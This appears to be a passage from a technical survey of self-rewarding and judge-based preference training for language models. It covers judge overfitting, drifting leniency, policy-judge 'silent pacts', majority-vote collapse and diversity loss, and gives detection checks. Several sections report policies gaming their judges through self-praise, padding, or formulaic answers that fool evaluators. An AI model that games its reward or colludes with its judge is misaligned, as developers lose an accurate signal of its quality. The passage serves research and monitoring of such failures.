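Liskowski and Krawiec found a workable compromise in *Discovery of Implicit Objectives by Compression of Interaction Matrix in Test-Based Problems*. Their algorithm groups tests on which the candidates get similar results, averages the results within each group, and treats each group as a separate objective. They tried it on a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation. Over 120 runs, the best strategies scored 91.3% on average with two groups, compared with 81.5% when the algorithm added all the results into one score.

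More groups gave smaller gains, and five groups scored 86.0%. Splitting the tests into two groups at random scored only 83.6%, so most of the improvement came from grouping tests that measure the same skill rather than from having two objectives.

A preference loop could use this idea by forming a pair only when the chosen answer is at least as good as the rejected one in each of a few groups of criteria. This would leave fewer pairs, but good formatting could no longer make up for false claims. It wouldn't prevent self-praise, though, if one judge scores every criterion and the praise raises all the scores.

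### Adding random tests

Another way to cover untested skills is to include random tests. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) compared five ways of choosing opponents for programs learning the board game Othello. Each program was a list of 64 weights, one per square. Each method was run 120 times, with a million games per run.

| Opponents during training | Result against random opponents | Result against the other methods' players |
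|---|---|---|
| Random only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| A separate population of tests, half replaced by random opponents | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Members of the same population, half replaced by random opponents | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Members of the same population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate population of tests only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

The method that uses only random opponents trains directly for the first measure, so doing well on it doesn't show that random opponents are enough. Its players came fourth of five against the other methods' players, which had evolved to be strong.

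One objection to random tests is that they can't teach a candidate to beat strong opponents. Evidence from Jaśkowski and colleagues supports this. They generated 500,000 random strategies, and none scored as much as 80% against other random strategies, so a player that meets only such opponents never faces a strong one. Mixing random and evolved opponents works better, and it improved results in both kinds of coevolution, even against strong players. The researchers suspect that random opponents prevent forgetting, but they didn't test this.

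Pagie and Mitchell's results strengthen the objection. With random bit strings as tests, evolution found a high-quality strategy in only 2 of 100 runs, compared with 86 when the strings evolved too. Mediocre programs looked for a long block of identical bits and assumed that it matched the majority, and the evolved strings exploited this weakness. For example, a string of mostly zeros with a long block of ones would fool these programs.

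Programs may also overfit to such targeted, adversarial tests. In another version, only the proportion of ones in each string could evolve, and the bits were arranged at random. Just 23 runs found a high-quality strategy, but the best programs in those runs correctly classified an average of 80% of new strings, against 76% with fully evolved strings. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the two averages cover different numbers of successful runs.

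For a language model, the best equivalent of random tests is a fixed share of prompts drawn from real use, without filtering for difficulty. A problem-writing model can supply the rest. Randomly chosen rival answers would be less useful, because most would soon be too weak to improve a good policy. Random prompts also don't correct a judge that has the same bias on every prompt.

### Several judges or a changing rubric

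Several judges may not all share one judge's weakness. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 fools the judge. Suppose developers instead average the marks of four judges. An answer that fools only one of them gets three marks of −2 and one of 6, which average to 0, so it no longer beats good answers. But answers that fool all four still beat good answers. If these make up one in 100,000 of the original policy's answers, the collapse happens just over three rounds later.

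Rentschler and Roberts saw much the same thing. Their ensemble combined the policy's own judgement with those of three frozen models, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The ensemble was a fairly strong test because it averaged log probabilities, so a very low probability from any one model would have lowered the reward sharply. The policy found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

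Wolf and colleagues also got little from ensembles of small reward models trained in successive rounds. Averaging the models' scores did no better than using the latest model. With larger reward models, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both did nearly as well as pooling all the labels. Ensembles may therefore help more when their members are more accurate.

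Developers can instead keep the evaluator and change the questions it answers. Rentschler and Roberts did this after their model learned to justify whatever answer it was given. They asked the evaluator whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the correct one. The model trained with this question reached more than 80% accuracy when the supplied answers were random. In a separate experiment, asking about the solution's length and supplying its character count nearly halved the average length without significantly reducing accuracy.

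These changes worked against weaknesses the researchers had already noticed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites research in which developers repeatedly refine a rubric. This could extend the approach to weaknesses that appear during training. Like Hillis's parasites, a changing rubric can target an exploit once it becomes common. As with changing opponents, an old exploit can return once no criterion penalizes it, so developers should keep the old criteria when they add new ones.

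An ensemble of judges can block an exploit that nobody has noticed, but only if the judges disagree about it. If the exploit fools every judge, revising the rubric can still block it once somebody notices. Neither method replaces verified answers, which were the only remedy in Rentschler and Roberts' long runs that prevented the collapse without stopping training early.

### Catching it in a running loop

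Overfitting is most likely when a judge rewards something the policy can produce without doing the task, such as length or confident wording, and when no verified answers contribute to the reward. The risk grows with every round after real quality levels off. Overspecialisation is likely whenever the prompts or criteria cover only some of the skills that matter, even if the judge isn't faulty.

Developers can test the judge for weaknesses before training begins. They can collect 500 answers they know are wrong and have the judge score three versions of each: the original, one with a sentence of self-praise added, and one padded to twice the length. If either change raises the average score, the policy can learn to exploit it.

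The most useful measurement during training is the gap between the judge's scores and an independent measure of quality. After every round, the policy should answer 500 held-out prompts with known answers, including some that test skills outside the training loop. The developer can then plot accuracy for each skill alongside answer length and the judge's average score. For tasks without known answers, the outside judges from the master tournament can compare each checkpoint with the starting model.

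If the judge's marks rise while accuracy on the task falls, the policy is exploiting the judge. If accuracy rises on that task but falls on others, the policy is overspecialising. When accuracy is near 90%, a drop of more than four points over all 500 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, though results for a single skill need a larger sample. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimised policies rarely recover if training continues, so training should restart from a checkpoint before the decline, with a corrected judge or broader prompts.

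## When the judge changes together with the model

A frozen judge keeps the same weaknesses, so developers can find and correct for them. In a self-rewarding loop the policy is also the judge, so every round of training changes both. The judge may become more accurate, as Yuan and colleagues hoped, but it may also become more lenient towards the policy's habits, in which case the scores look good even though the answers have stopped improving.

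### How coupled players settle for less

Coevolution researchers call the second outcome a *mediocre stable state*, a term Ficici and Pollack used in a 1998 paper. In game theory, it is a poor Nash equilibrium, which the two parties could improve on only by changing together.

*Co-evolutionary Learning* (Sklar, Blair and Pollack, 1998) explains how this happens by treating learning as a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher tries to find the student's weaknesses, while the student tries to placate the teacher and avoid further correction. The two can collude by playing the same kinds of games over and over, or by forming a "silent pact" to trade easy wins or play for draws. Neither has to intend this, because training keeps whatever pair of habits scores well together.

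In this invented example, a policy can write either a proof it has checked or one that only looks plausible, and a judge can either check each step or skim. Each cell lists the policy's reward first, then the judge's.

| | Judge skims | Judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible proof | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Checked proof | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the policy writes plausible proofs and the judge skims them, either one loses a point by becoming more careful alone. So neither changes, although each would get 4 points if both became more careful.

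Backgammon is the best-known case in which self-play avoided this trap. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998), a small neural network played slightly altered copies of itself, and any copy that won more than half the games replaced it. Play improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity", because of luck rather than collusion. It may take hundreds of games to show which of two similar players is better, so weaker copies sometimes took over.

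Pollack and Blair then had the players repeat each game with the same dice and the order of play reversed, and moved the champion only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger. They also raised the threshold for success from three wins in four games to five in six, and later to seven in eight. If the games were independent, a challenger that wins 55% of its games would meet the first threshold 1.6 times as often as one that wins 45%, and the last threshold 3.5 times as often. The final network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program trained on an expert's preferences. Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that his own 1992 networks had done substantially better.

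Pollack and Blair attribute the absence of collusion to backgammon itself. The game has no draws, the dice push players into unfamiliar positions, and a few lucky rolls can reverse a game, so a weak player sometimes beats a strong one. A language model's judge has none of these protections. It can award ties, and no game rule overturns a verdict that suits both sides.

Disengagement and overfitting can also leave real quality flat, but they have different effects on the marks:

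| | Repeated marks for the same answers | Starting judge's marks for new answers | Current judge's marks for new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Tie or vary at random | Level | Level |
| Overfitting a frozen judge | Agree | Rise | The same, because the judge hasn't changed |
| Mediocre stable state | Agree | Level or falling | High and steady |

### Why shared weights cause drift

Language-model judges tend to rate their own writing above equally good writing by others, a tendency called *self-preference bias*. Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that familiarity is the main cause, because judges overrated text to which they assigned high probability, regardless of who wrote it. Training makes chosen answers more probable, so if the policy is also the judge, these answers become more familiar to it and it is more likely to choose similar ones in the next round.

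This feedback is easiest to see when the model's own probabilities act as the judge, as in the replay method DICE, where an answer's mark depends on how much training has raised its probability. If earlier training happened to raise the probability of answer A more than that of answer B, A gets the higher mark and becomes the chosen answer, and DPO then widens the gap. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, prove that such a loop converges. Neither labelling pairs according to the model's current preferences nor training on those labels can increase the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero. But the same argument would hold if every initial preference were wrong, so convergence is not evidence of quality.

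For the same reason, a rise in self-assigned marks is hard to interpret. Let $S(i,j)$ be the average mark that the judge from round $i$ gives to the answers from round $j$. The rise between the start and round $t$ has two parts:

$$S(t,t) - S(0,0) = \underbrace{S(t,0) - S(0,0)}_{\text{change in the judge}} + \underbrace{S(t,t) - S(t,0)}_{\text{change in the answers}}$$

If the average score rises from 4.1 to 4.8, but the new judge would give the original answers 4.7, then only 0.1 of the rise comes from the answers. Even that 0.1 may be an overestimate, because it depends on the new judge's scores.

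### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a study by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds direct training for the judge, which the self-generated rounds in Yuan and colleagues' loop lacked. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays three roles in each round:

1. As the writer, it gives seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. As the judge, it marks every answer eleven times out of five, with a written justification each time. The average marks determine the preference pairs, with a correction that favours shorter answers when marks are close.
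3. As a *meta-judge*, it takes the answer whose marks varied most and compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair for training the judge.

DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair. The researchers ran four rounds but trained the judge only in the first two. For comparison, they ran the same loop without judge training. Both versions began with fine-tuning on human-ranked evaluation data.

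| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-corrected win rate, judge trained | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| Length-corrected win rate, judge not trained | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, judge trained | 61.66% | 60.06% | 61.57% | 63.43% | 64.50% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, judge not trained | 61.66% | 55.17% | 54.89% | 61.13% | 64.44% |
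| Agreement with people, judge trained | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |
| Agreement with people, judge not trained | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, and the rows for agreement with GPT-4 concern the answers that each judge ranked best and worst.

Answers clearly improved by GPT-4's standard, and training the judge accounts for about four points of the final win rate. Whether that training improved judging is less clear. The trained judge agreed more with GPT-4 in the early rounds, but the untrained one had caught up by the fourth. On a second set of pairs, chosen by GPT-4, the trained judge still led by 57.4% to 53.0%, but this set had only 170 pairs. Agreement with people peaked in the second round and then fell back to its starting level. The researchers think this happened because the model's own answers had become too different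 from the human-ranked ones.

A policy can improve a good deal while its judge gets no better at predicting human rankings, because a judge that is right somewhat more often than not still pushes training in a useful direction. Rising win rates are therefore weak evidence that the judge has improved.

The experiment also shows directly that the judges became more lenient. The researchers had successive judges mark the same answers, all written by the original model. After two rounds of judge training, the average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7.

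The meta-judge's preference for higher marks explains much of this. When two judgements gave different marks, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices teaches the judge to mark generously, which makes the writer's work look better. This closely resembles a silent pact. It also causes disengagement, because the marks cluster near the top of the scale, which the researchers report made it harder to tell answers apart.

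An outside judge doesn't necessarily do better. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, to choose the answer pairs in the first round, the win rate was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% using the model's own judgements. They suspect that the outside judge favoured long answers.

### Using consistency as a check

If no outside judge is available, a developer can at least check whether the model ranks answers consistently from one version to the next. CREAM does this by comparing the current model with its predecessor. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and both versions rank them using their own probabilities. The *consistency rate* $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs for one prompt, the rate for that prompt is 0.8.

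Training then combines the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for reversed labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})$$

Training pushes each pair's DPO margin $\hat r$, defined earlier, in proportion to $C - \sigma(\hat r)$. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider margin, but here the push stops when $\sigma(\hat r)$ reaches $C$. If two versions of the model agree no more often than chance, $C$ is about 0.5 and training pushes the margin toward zero, which removes the preference.

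Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 over five rounds of preference training and compared it with ordinary self-rewarding. The ordinary loop also used the model's own probabilities as its judge. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics.

| Preference rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
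| CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

After two rounds, the ordinary loop still looked slightly better than the starting model. By the fifth, it had lost more than 11 points, and its score on school mathematics had fallen from 78.4% to 59.3%. CREAM prevented this decline. Its measured consistency rate seems to matter, because after two rounds a version with a fixed, hand-tuned rate reached only 81.29%, and reducing the weight of the DPO loss gave only 81.32%.

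However, CREAM depends on the model's initial ability. Although CREAM's judge became more consistent, Llama 2, a weaker model, rose only from 49.35% to 50.51% in two rounds, while the same loop with an external reward model reached 59.35%. With Llama 3, CREAM slightly outperformed the external reward model.

Successive judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In the second round, CREAM's judge agreed with its predecessor on 92% of answer pairs, compared with 46% for ordinary self-rewarding. Yet in Wang and colleagues' separate tests, the judges picked the better answer no more than 70% of the time. Two judges that were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only 58% of pairs. The 92% agreement therefore suggests that the new judge repeated most of its predecessor's mistakes.

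*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges within the same model. The first is the model prompted to evaluate responses. The second scores a response by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs over three rounds, even on pairs the model had already trained on. They would disagree about as often if one of them chose at random, and the prompted judge was right only about half the time on the RewardBench benchmark.

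Their method adds a penalty when the two judges disagree and at least one is confident. It trains on an answer pair only if both pick the same winner, and the current model relabels the pairs as training proceeds. They ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each:

| Judge | Length-corrected win rate, before and after | School mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written judgement | 10.65% → 10.74% | 35.41% → 35.63% |
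| The model's own probabilities | 10.66% → 14.15% | 37.45% → 37.68% |
| An external reward model | 10.18% → 15.91% | 37.23% → 35.10% |
| Both internal judges, trained to agree | 10.81% → 24.92% | 36.62% → 36.47% |

The gain in win rate is large and exceeds the gain with the external judge. Accuracy on school mathematics didn't improve, although Zhou and colleagues note that the training prompts had little to do with mathematics. They also found a clear case of false progress in the ordinary loop. When they started from a stronger version of Mistral, the plain win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, but answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. After adjusting for length, the win rate barely moved, from 23.52% to 24.01%.

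Keeping only the pairs on which two imperfect judges agree can make the labels more accurate if the judges' mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. But if training makes them agree on everything without making either more accurate, the filter removes nothing and the labels are still 60% right. The method therefore works only if consistency training also improves accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that it did on RewardBench with the stronger Mistral model, where accuracy rose from round to round, though three rounds are too few to show whether it would keep rising.

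### The case for optimism

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical argument that self-rewarding corrects a poor start, and does so exponentially fast in the number of rounds. In their model, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. They measure the quality of the policy by its *condition number*,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

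where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's most probable answer to prompt $x$. A policy that gives its favourite answer 40% of the time on every prompt has a condition number of 2.5. One that is always certain has a condition number of 1.

A single round can fail if the condition number is high. A diffuse policy rarely produces its favourite answer, so a limited sample contains little information about which answer that is. Fu and colleagues prove that in some cases, whatever the algorithm, the share of prompts on which no answer gets more than half the probability is at least of the order of

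$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training can choose from.

The argument for many rounds has three steps:

1. The chance that the new policy is unsure of its favourite answer is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}/n}$, plus a small term for the pull towards the previous policy.
2. The new condition number depends on how often the policy is unsure, so it is at most a constant plus a term that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}$.
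3. A square root grows more slowly than the number itself, so a large condition number shrinks from round to round towards a fixed level.

The result is a bound on how often the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The bound is the sum of a fixed part $F$ and a part $K_T$ that depends on the starting policy, divided by $\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two parts are

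$$F = c^{-1/2}, \qquad K_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Only $K_T$ contains the initial condition number, and $K_T$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive, that the pull towards the previous policy is weak, and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

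Despite the exponential recovery, extra rounds can at most halve the bound, because $c$ also covers the starting policy. The starting condition number therefore can't exceed $1/c$, and $K_T$ can't exceed $F$. A poor start still weakens the bound through $c$, however many rounds follow. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.04$ and $\kappa_0 = 25$, the sum $F + K_T$ falls from 10 after one round to about 5.2 after three, and it never falls below 5.

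The bound is weaker for long answers. If a model gives its most likely next word 90% probability at every step, a 100-word answer made of those words has a probability of about 0.00003, and $F$ is about 194. If the omitted constants are near 1, the bound with 5,000 samples is then above 1, which rules nothing out because the bounded quantity is a probability.

### Does consistency imply quality?

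A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns the policy's confidence in its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time. With unlimited data, the update raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the previous policy. If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities:

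| Round | Favourite wrong answer | Right answer | Condition number | Average self-assigned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 2.50 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 2.16 | −1.03 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 1.74 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.37 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 1.12 | −0.34 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 1.01 | −0.07 |

The condition number and the reward improve in every round, while the right answer almost disappears. The theorem requires a much smaller $\beta$, which would make this happen faster.

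The same process improves accuracy when the model's most probable answer is correct. Squaring the probabilities never changes which answer is most probable, so accuracy approaches the share of prompts on which the original model's most probable answer was correct. If that share is 70% and a random sample from the model is correct 50% of the time, self-rewarding can raise accuracy by at most 20 points. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that training mostly made models better at selecting answers they could already produce. Rewarding the majority answer has the same limit.

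The failures observed so far don't contradict the theorem, because they involve quantities it doesn't cover. The ordinary loop in CREAM's experiments used a log-probability ratio, and its accuracy fell on outside tests. Rentschler and Roberts rewarded the policy for a favourable verdict, not for confidence in its own answer. Yuan and colleagues' loop used marks from a written rubric, so its early gains aren't direct evidence for the theorem either.

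### How much outside evidence is enough?

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces many failures of coevolution to the lack of an evaluation reference that is stable but keeps improving. Freezing the judge makes it stable but stops it from improving, and a judge that teaches itself can change without getting better. The obvious way to get both stability and improvement is to use evidence from outside the loop. Funes, Sklar and colleagues, for example, coevolved programs for the video game Tron with internet users as the opposing population, so the programs had to beat people as well as one another.

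Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open model released in July 2025, was trained with a judge that changed along with it. According to its technical report, the model's critic compares pairs of the model's own answers to open-ended prompts, using written criteria. Some criteria forbid an answer to open with praise for the user or to explain why it is a good answer, which should discourage self-praise. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also keeps updating the critic on the model's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. The critic therefore changes with the model, but partly in response to evidence that neither of them controls.

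The report describes this design but doesn't isolate its effect, so it is unclear how far accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to judging an essay. A critic that learns to spot false steps in a proof may also get better at spotting them in an argument, but there is no obvious reason this would reduce its bias toward long answers or a confident tone.

A simple model shows how the amount of evidence matters. Suppose that in each round, outside evidence first removes a share $a$ of the leniency built up so far, and the judge then becomes more lenient by $d$ marks. If $b_t$ is the leniency after round $t$, then

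$$b_{t+1} = (1-a)\,b_t + d$$

which settles at $d/a$. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the average mark for unchanged answers rose by about 0.3 per round. At that rate, removing half the leniency each round would hold it at 0.6 marks, but removing a tenth would let it grow towards 3 marks, more than a five-point scale has room for. A little evidence slows the drift without preventing it, unless the drift is already slow.

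The required share of checked examples could still be small. Rentschler and Roberts needed known answers for only 1% of problems, but those problems came from the same task as the rest. No comparable experiment gives a figure for a judge of open-ended writing. For such a judge, the range of tasks the checked examples cover probably matters more than the number of examples, because examples from one kind of task can't correct an error that appears only in another.

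### Telling a better judge from a more lenient one

Training is most likely to settle into a mediocre stable state when the starting model judges poorly, the judge receives no outside evidence, and the judge either shares the policy's weights or learns from its own verdicts. The first two rounds may show no sign of this, as in CREAM's comparison loop.

To detect drift, a developer can keep 500 answers from the starting model and have each round's judge mark them again. If the average mark rises, the judge has become more lenient. The starting judge should also mark each round's new answers. If the current judge's marks keep rising and the starting judge's don't, either the model and judge have drifted together or the current judge has learned to recognise quality that the starting judge missed.

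Outside labels can show whether the judge is drifting or the policy has stopped improving too early. After each round, people or a checking program should label 300 pairs of the newest answers, since agreement on old answers may not carry over to new ones. If the judge agrees with about three-quarters of the labels, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If agreement falls while the judge's scores rise, the judge is drifting. If scores and agreement are both steady and the policy has stopped improving, the developer can train one more round from the same checkpoint with a more accurate outside judge. If the policy then improves, it had not reached the limit of its ability.

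## Loss of diversity

A judge that shares the policy's weights tends to favour the kind of answer the policy already gives, and each round of training then makes that kind more common. Some narrowing is intended, since a model that has learned to multiply should always answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8. Narrowing does harm when the policy stops producing some answers that are correct or that some users would prefer, and later rounds cannot reward an answer that never appears among the samples.

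### Four kinds of diversity

| Variety among | How to measure it | An extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt | Effective number of different answers | All 32 samples agree |
| Answers to different prompts | The same number, after pooling the final answers to all prompts | The model answers "0" to everything |
| Checkpoints of one run | Share of prompts on which their most common answers differ | An archive holds only near-copies |
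| Separately trained models | Problems that at least one model solves, minus those that the best model solves | Every model fails on the same problems |

The *effective number* of answers is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples that give answer $i$. If 16 of 32 samples give one answer and two other answers get eight each, the effective number is 2.8, slightly below 3 because one answer dominates. A model that solves every arithmetic problem correctly every time scores 1 on each prompt but scores high once the answers are pooled. A model that answers "0" to everything scores 1 both ways.

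Long answers almost never match exactly, so researchers compare their wording or their meaning. The *Vendi score*, for example, gives an effective number of distinct answers, counting similar ones as partly the same. Measures of wording alone can miss a collapse in diversity. *REI* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, sorted each proposal into one of five categories, such as changes to the optimizer or to the attention mechanism. Over 50 training steps, the variety of two-word sequences fell by only 2% to 8%, while models drifted towards a single category of idea. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise found that one count of distinct phrases stayed level or rose as the variety of meanings fell.

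The same study compared two models that went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. The model that writes out its reasoning lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while the one that answers directly lost most of it in DPO. DPO restored a little variety on a few mathematics and programming tasks. So preference training can cause the loss, but a model may have already lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning.

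### Useful concentration and harmful collapse

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and *pass@32* is the chance that at least one of 32 is correct. Suppose policy A solves every problem 40% of the time, while policy B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. B's pass@1 is higher, at 60% against 40%, but A's pass@32 is almost 100% and B's is still 60%.

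B is better for a user who reads only one answer. A is better if a program can pick out the correct answer. A also gives further training more to work with, because B's samples on any one problem all get the same score.

Training can narrow a model's answers too much even when every reward is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the training questions a model solved during reinforcement learning, and found that it eventually solved fewer than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. Its answers had become less varied on all questions, and most of all on those it hadn't solved. Training had narrowed the answers to solved questions, and this narrowing spread to questions where the model still needed to try different approaches.

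### How an early lead grows

Biologists describe how selection changes the shares of types in a population with *replicator dynamics*. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $f_i$, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j p_j f_j$$

An answer becomes more common when its reward is above average, and the further above, the faster. Reinforcement learning over a fixed set of answers approximately follows this equation, as Hwang and Hwang (2026) note in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*

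In a self-play preference loop, the reward is the answer's expected win rate against the current policy, as in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025). A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so $\bar f = 1/2$. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes more common, and one that wins 45% becomes rarer.

Now suppose that the reward is agreement, meaning the chance that another sample gives the same answer. Then $f_i = p_i$. If four answers have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the average reward is 0.30. The first answer grows, the second holds steady for a moment, and the other two shrink. The leader's growth then lifts the average above 0.30, and the second answer starts to shrink too. For any two answers,

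$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j$$

so the more common answer always extends its lead. Correctness appears nowhere in the equation. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the corresponding result for majority votes: the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues analysed amplifies an early lead in the same way.

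When the reward is a win rate, an answer gains no advantage from being common, so a rare answer can take over if the judge prefers it. But if the judge favours familiar text, being common does raise an answer's win rate.

The same feedback affects whole approaches to a problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for competing strategies under GRPO and two related methods. Shares shift quickly between strategies but slowly among solutions within a strategy, so a strategy with an early advantage crowds out the others before training has improved them much.

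### Training on majority votes

The clearest evidence of this feedback comes from majority-vote training, where an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. This method closely resembles a self-generated preference loop because the training signal comes from the model's own samples and needs no human labels. Unlike a vote, however, a preference judge can compare outputs without exactly matching final answers, such as essays, and can prefer a rare answer.

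Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 answers per problem. On two of three training sets, its best accuracy on new competition problems matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the self-assigned reward jumped, and the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

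The same collapse appears in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where a model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its samples agreed, so both answers earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a collapse onto 0. It reduced the problem by using the answers to a reworded question as labels for the original. Training on both wordings without this cross-check didn't help.

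Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A small validation set with correct answers, just 1% of the data, was enough to stop training near its peak.
- Votes from the frozen starting model kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse over three passes through the data, and they could find these problems without labels by looking for large majorities.

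### Three regimes of exploration

A common remedy is to add an *exploration* term that keeps probability spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang worked out how strong it has to be. In their simplest case there are $n$ possible answers, the reward is agreement, and a term of strength $c$ pulls every answer towards probability $1/n$:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Bigl(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr) + c\Bigl(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Bigr)$$

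Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the leader's growth to zero and cancelling the factor $nM-1$, which is zero only when all answers are equal, gives

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M = \tfrac12$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$. If the strength is above this value, no answer can stay ahead. At $M = 1/n$ the right-hand side equals $1/n$, and if the strength is below this value, even a uniform policy is unstable. For ten answers, the two boundaries are about 0.278 and 0.1.

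| Strength $c$, ten answers | Where a policy with one leading answer ends up |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The leader reaches 95%, however small its initial lead |
| 0.20 | The leader reaches 76% if it starts above 24%, and otherwise falls back to 10% |
| 0.30 | Every answer ends at 10% |

The starting point decides the outcome between the boundaries, so exploration works best early. Stopping a leader that starts at 15% requires an exploration strength of 0.14, while stopping one that starts at 40% requires 0.27. The boundaries also depend on the reward, and are 0.363 and 0.766 for a majority vote among 16 samples. Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only how fast the policy collapses.

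Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer in the samples, but it can't make that answer the most common one. To overtake the leading answer, the minority answer would first have to become equally probable. Training would then affect both answers in the same way, so they would stay equally probable. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes the answers by something other than frequency, such as a correctness check.

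Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 128 competition problems from MATH-500. They chose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. The model wrote eight solutions per problem. When seven solutions agree and one differs, the differing one scores higher only if the bonus strength exceeds $1/\log 7$, or 0.514.

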